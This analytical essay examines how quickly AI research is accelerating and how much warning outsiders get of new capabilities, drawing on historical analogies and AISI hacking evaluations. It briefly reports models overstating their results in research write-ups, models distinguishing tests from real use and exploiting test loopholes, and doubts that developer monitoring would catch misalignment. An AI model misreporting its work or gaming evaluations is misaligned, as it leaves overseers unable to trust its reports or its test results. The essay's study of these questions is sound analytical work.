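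At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report. He may have used the term loosely to mean any use of AI in building AI, or things may have changed in the few weeks between the two. The October report at least included measurements, while his remark came in an interview about a product.

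OpenAI has published more detail than either of its rivals. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the amount of code written and the number of experiments run, because research has many possible bottlenecks. A follow-up in November measured what the agents could finish by themselves. They completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks on training runs, but at only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

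Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurts would require this unevenness. If AI handles the checks and people still have to write the difficult code, the code soon takes up most of the time. Suppose AI makes 79 hours of a 100-hour project ten times as fast and doesn't help with the other 21. The project then takes 28.9 hours, which is 3.5 times as fast. Making the 79 hours of work a hundred times as fast would raise the overall speedup only to 4.6 times.

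### Can AI invent a new method?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI models can invent new methods, the part of research that matters most for both routes. They chose models that had never seen a recent training technique invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had to find a new method that worked as well as this technique, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

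This is fairly good evidence that neither model could replace an inventive researcher, but it covers only one invention. The comparison is also harsh, because Owen and Bye chose a technique that had succeeded, and most researchers who try to invent something with a few thousand dollars don't match a successful published result. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to a group of people. Repeating the test with newer models is difficult because they may have read about the answer, as two of them already had.

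### Which findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once one asks what each source measured.

| Source | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **METR** | 1.9 times the old pace | Progress on benchmarks at Anthropic |
| **Google DeepMind** | No significant speed-up | Progress at Google |
| **Anthropic staff** | About 12 times as fast | Employees' impression of their own work |
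| **OpenAI** | 46 per cent of tasks completed | What AI finishes without help |
| **Owen and Bye** | 15 and 2 per cent of the human gain | Whether AI can invent a method by itself |

OpenAI's figures and Owen and Bye's test are consistent with METR's findings. AI can double the pace of research while people still choose the ideas and repair the failures, and METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Google's report is also consistent with METR's findings, since one company may be ahead of another or use AI differently. But Google's report and METR's own estimate of 1.4, which included all developers, both count against treating Anthropic's figure as typical of the industry.

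The main disagreement is over whether the acceleration will sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so, while still expecting very rapid progress compared with other technologies. The calculation draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 ÷ 9). Because both estimates rely on the same model, the large gap between them shows that its inputs are very uncertain.

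Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's study makes that claim harder to defend, though it does not refute it, because a doubled pace is not a runaway one. Lifland and colleagues infer from the study that each extra point on the index has recently been adding more to research than before. If so, the 9 per cent figure is out of date, and the true figure may be approaching 15 per cent, or may already have passed it at Anthropic.

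In November Naam noted that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied AI could by now handle tasks more than 100 times as long as those it manages inside OpenAI and Google. This is a serious objection to using the scenario as a timetable for ordinary research work. It is weaker against the revised forecast, which relies mainly on the measured pace at Anthropic. Anthropic has not released comparable data, and Naam calls that secrecy irresponsible in a company that says it may soon double its rate of progress.

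Anthropic could settle part of the argument by publishing how much of its research spending goes to people, experiments and running its own models, and how each has grown. Cunningham and colleagues ask all developers for these figures so that outsiders can calculate the return to research instead of assuming that it is 1. Outsiders would still need to measure how much each new model adds to research. The best test would be to randomly assign teams the new model or the old one and compare what they achieve.

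## How much warning does each pattern give?

However fast AI research is speeding up, other people's chance to prepare for a new capability depends on the warning time. This has two parts. The first is notice of the idea, which runs from the first public evidence that something may be possible to the first working demonstration. The second is the development lag that follows.

| | First public evidence | Working demonstration | Use on a large scale | Notice of the idea | Development lag |
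|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ammonia** | Measurements of the equilibrium, about 1907 | July 1909 | September 1913 | 2 years | 4 years |
| **Penicillin** | Fleming's paper, 1929 | Mouse experiment, May 1940 | 1944 | 11 years | 4 years |
| **Transistor** | A patent, 1930 | December 1947 | 1952 | 18 years | 4 to 5 years |
| **Ceramic superconductors** | None | January 1986 | Not yet | None | Over 40 years so far |
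| **Nuclear weapons** | Papers on fission, 1939 | July 1945 | August 1945 | 6½ years | 3 weeks |

Several of these dates are debatable. In the 1930 patent, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld described a field-effect amplifier that nobody is known to have made work at the time. The total warning time is more reliable than its split into periods before and after the demonstration, because moving the demonstration date lengthens one period and shortens the other. The total ranged from 6 to 22 years for the four technologies that reached large-scale use, though four famous cases cannot establish a minimum.

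A surprising discovery did not necessarily leave people less time to prepare. Hardly anyone expected a ceramic to superconduct at 93 kelvin, but engineers have had four decades to consider how to use it. People also wasted some of the warning they had. For most of the 11 years after Fleming's paper on penicillin, almost nobody tried to turn it into a drug.

### From fission to the bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and looked for heavy elements such as radium among the products. Instead they found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. They published the result on 6 January 1939. Their colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Each split released about 200 million electronvolts, roughly 20 million times as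 much energy as a molecule of TNT releases when it explodes.

A bomb also needs a chain reaction. In March 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris reported that a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes k more, one split leads to kⁿ after n generations. The reaction dies out if k is below 1. If k is 2, the 80th generation contains 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) splits, enough to use up roughly half a kilogram of uranium in about a millionth of a second. Leo Szilard, who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, asked the Paris group to keep its results secret, but it published them.

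By the end of 1939 physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission, so any government that employed a physicist could have learned of the danger. But nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. Niels Bohr had concluded that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and he thought that separating enough of it would take the industry of a whole country. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939, and the American government's first grant for the research was $6,000.

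In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both by then in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235. The estimate was far too low, but their secret memorandum persuaded British officials to take the idea of a bomb seriously. American physicists began withholding their papers that summer. The missing papers were evidence only to someone who knew what the journals used to print. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried work on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

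Making the fissile material took most of the time and money. The United States spent about $2 billion, mainly on plants in Tennessee and Washington State, and employed about 125,000 people at the peak. Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and three weeks later an American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with an untested bomb of a different design.

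The first version of a technology, like the first Atlantic cable or the point-contact transistor, is often too poor to matter much. The atomic bomb was an exception because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fissile material, which was extremely scarce. Its makers had to solve most of the practical problems before they had anything to demonstrate.

A reader of physics journals therefore had six and a half years' notice that a bomb might be possible, but almost no warning that one was about to be built. Several German physicists who had worked on uranium during the war were prisoners in England when they heard about Hiroshima, and at first they didn't believe the news.

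### How far does this hold for software?

Ammonia, penicillin and the atomic bomb took years to arrive largely because people had to build plants to make them. AI developers also need data centres, which take years to plan and build. But unlike a uranium enrichment plant, which has only one use, a data centre can train and run almost any model, so somebody who finds a better training method can use it at once on existing computers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released an early version of o1.

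A developer that restricts a dangerous model gains some time, but competitors soon catch up. In a simulated attack on a company network, models that anyone can download were about seven months behind the leading ones, according to The Decoder. AISI, which ran the test, had put the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months in 2025. It warned that its measurements do not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

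The computing power needed to run a model slows some uses more than others. The Decoder reports that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the downloadable GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46,000, which a criminal gang could afford. An AI able to do most office work would spread more slowly, because using it everywhere would take a huge number of chips, a lot of electricity and years of reorganisation inside firms. The history of plants and factories is therefore a fair guide to how fast AI will change the economy, though not to how soon somebody will misuse it.

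Some abilities can be used as soon as they are discovered. GPT-3 was already in use when a few users discovered that it could solve harder problems by working step by step. If such an ability is dangerous, people can misuse it the same day it is discovered.

### A trend gives notice only if someone knows the danger level

When a capability accumulates, outsiders can track its progress, but they also have to know at what level it begins to matter. For example, anyone who knew that a simple processor needs about 2,000 components could have predicted from Moore's 1965 forecast that one would fit on a chip in 1970 or 1971. Intel's first microprocessor, with about 2,300 transistors, came out in 1971. Someone who didn't know how many components a processor needs could have predicted only that chips would get cheaper and more complex.

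Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some particular way when it scores 30 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than today's best model. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, and would rise by about 29 if the whole industry sped up as much as METR estimated for Anthropic.

| | At 15 points a year | At 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger level 30 points away** | 24 months | About 12 months |
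| **The same, after a jump worth seven months** | 17 months | About 5 months |
| **Danger level somewhere from 20 to 40 points away** | 16 to 32 months | 8 to 17 months |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that any danger begins 30 points from here. The last row shows that not knowing the level can matter as much as not knowing the pace.

A planner can also turn the calculation round and ask when to start preparing:

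starting score = danger score − yearly gain × (preparation time + allowance for a jump),

with both times in years. If preparations take a year and the planner allows seven months for a jump, they should begin 24 points below the danger level at the slower pace and 46 points below it at the faster one. With the danger 30 points away, that means starting in five months in one case and more than six months ago in the other.

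A general index may also be the wrong measure to track, since most of Mythos Preview's lead was specific to hacking. Even someone who knew the right danger level on the index would have wrongly predicted when hacking ability would reach it.

### How good have AI forecasts been?

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and 52 per cent by 2025. The best model solved 50.3 per cent by June 2022, so AI had made almost four years of expected progress in one. The forecasters also predicted a score of 57.1 per cent on an exam in 57 subjects, and the result was 67.5 per cent. They overestimated progress on only one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether image recognition could withstand deliberate interference.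 The next year's forecasts again underestimated progress on the language benchmarks.

Later forecasts mostly underestimated the pace of progress too. AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts had given a median date of 2030 for this, and people with an outstanding forecasting record had said 2035.

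Measured trends have needed correcting too. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections. Task length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the November rate and 5.9 times at the February rate, so a one-year plan based on the November estimate would have been wrong by a factor of about two even without the newer models.

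Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about two thirds as fast as the scenario implied. Because forecasts err in both directions, planners cannot correct them by applying a fixed factor.

Longer-range forecasts are even less stable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. They add that too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to know which methods are reliable, and recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for rather than to pick a date.

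### Two test networks in eight months

AISI's simulated company networks show how quickly a test can become outdated. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from scouting to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

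| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones** | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones** | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| **Cooling Tower** | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

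The first success on The Last Ones was less abrupt than it looks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anyone following the step counts could see that models were getting close. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, so the advance was not limited to one company.

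The Last Ones had weaknesses that its builders planted for models to find. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and that it would need harder tests. Zero Energy was one such test, with no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

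Both Astra models beat the Zero Energy network the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Few people outside the companies were better placed to forecast this. Forecasting is hard partly because a test takes five months to build, and if ability doubles every 4.7 months, models become about twice as capable in that time.

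The Zero Energy results overstate the risk to a well-run company. The AI Security Institute tested the models with their safeguards off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not apply to the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But these limitations don't account for the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, and its successors.

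A model's failure on a test is also weak reassurance. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could attack many kinds of target but not fully hardened ones. AISI later watched the same model repeatedly take over a hardened network. The tests used different targets, so the findings don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the September result might have felt safer than they should have.

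### What outsiders cannot see

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level in hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave defenders some notice by announcing, before it released GPT-6 Astra, that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It released the model on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*), but AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months later. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before that model's release, but published the results about two weeks after the release.

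Governments may learn of a capability before the public does. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days may be enough to test a model and warn a few operators of critical systems, but not to replace a hospital's old software. The public can't judge how well the arrangement works, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

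Independent evaluators often have less time. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API before the model's release, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

All these arrangements are timed relative to the release date, although a developer may use a model internally for months before then. The most capable model covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) was unreleased. The danger that a model speeds up AI research or acts against its developer's wishes begins with internal use, so 30 days before release may already be too late. The report also lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

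In October, METR published a review of the part of that report about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

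This matters more for warning than the reassuring conclusion does. If a risk is low because models are limited, it rises as they improve, and if Anthropic's methods cannot detect the rise, nobody outside the company will hear about it in time. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR (2026) had already made a similar criticism in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about a different danger, that of AI automating research.

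Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team does, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But access helps only as far as evaluators know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

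Tests could also miss a dangerous ability before release because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

### Which preparations suit which pattern?

Tracking trends works best for capabilities that accumulate. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy before 2030, and that governments should follow several indicators continuously, watching for sudden jumps as well as extrapolating trends. They suggest that planners should rethink when specific events occur, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months from METR's November estimate of about one working week, it would reach two weeks around March 2027, though only at a 50 per cent success rate. A government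 that adopted this trigger today might have to act on it in about three months.

The objection to tracking is that developers and evaluators can usually measure only what a program can check, and they run out of difficult tests. Constantly building new tests would help, but Zero Energy shows how quickly models can master even a good one. Governments could also pay for work on a test to begin well before they need it, on the assumption that models will be twice as good by the time it is ready.

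Capability thresholds suit deliberate breakthroughs, where outsiders know what developers might achieve but not when. In 1939, a sensible threshold for a nuclear bomb would have been a self-sustaining chain reaction, which came more than two and a half years before the first explosion. In AI, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks tie extra safeguards to particular abilities, though most such efforts are voluntary.

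Critics can fairly object that the companies set these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic's August report announced new thresholds for both automated research and biological and chemical weapons. Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking and released it with safeguards. Changing a threshold may be reasonable when the old one turns out to measure the wrong thing, but outsiders need to see the reasons to judge whether the change is justified.

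A threshold gives more notice if it takes effect when tests fail to rule out a danger, rather than when they confirm it. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. With this approach, some safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary, and they can hinder legitimate users such as biologists.

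General resilience is the best preparation for accidents and for abilities that nobody thought to test. After the Mythos Preview tests, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. These measures don't require a forecast, and they also protect against ordinary criminals, so the money is not wasted if AI progress slows.

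Resilience is easy to postpone because it has no deadline. A hospital manager choosing between replacing old software and hiring nurses can always put off the software for another year, and may need to see a threshold crossed or a trend continue before acting. Resilience also works much better against some dangers than others. Good backups help a company recover from a cyberattack, but they would have done little to help Hiroshima recover from the atomic bomb, and no precaution at a hospital can stop a misaligned model already operating inside its developer's systems.
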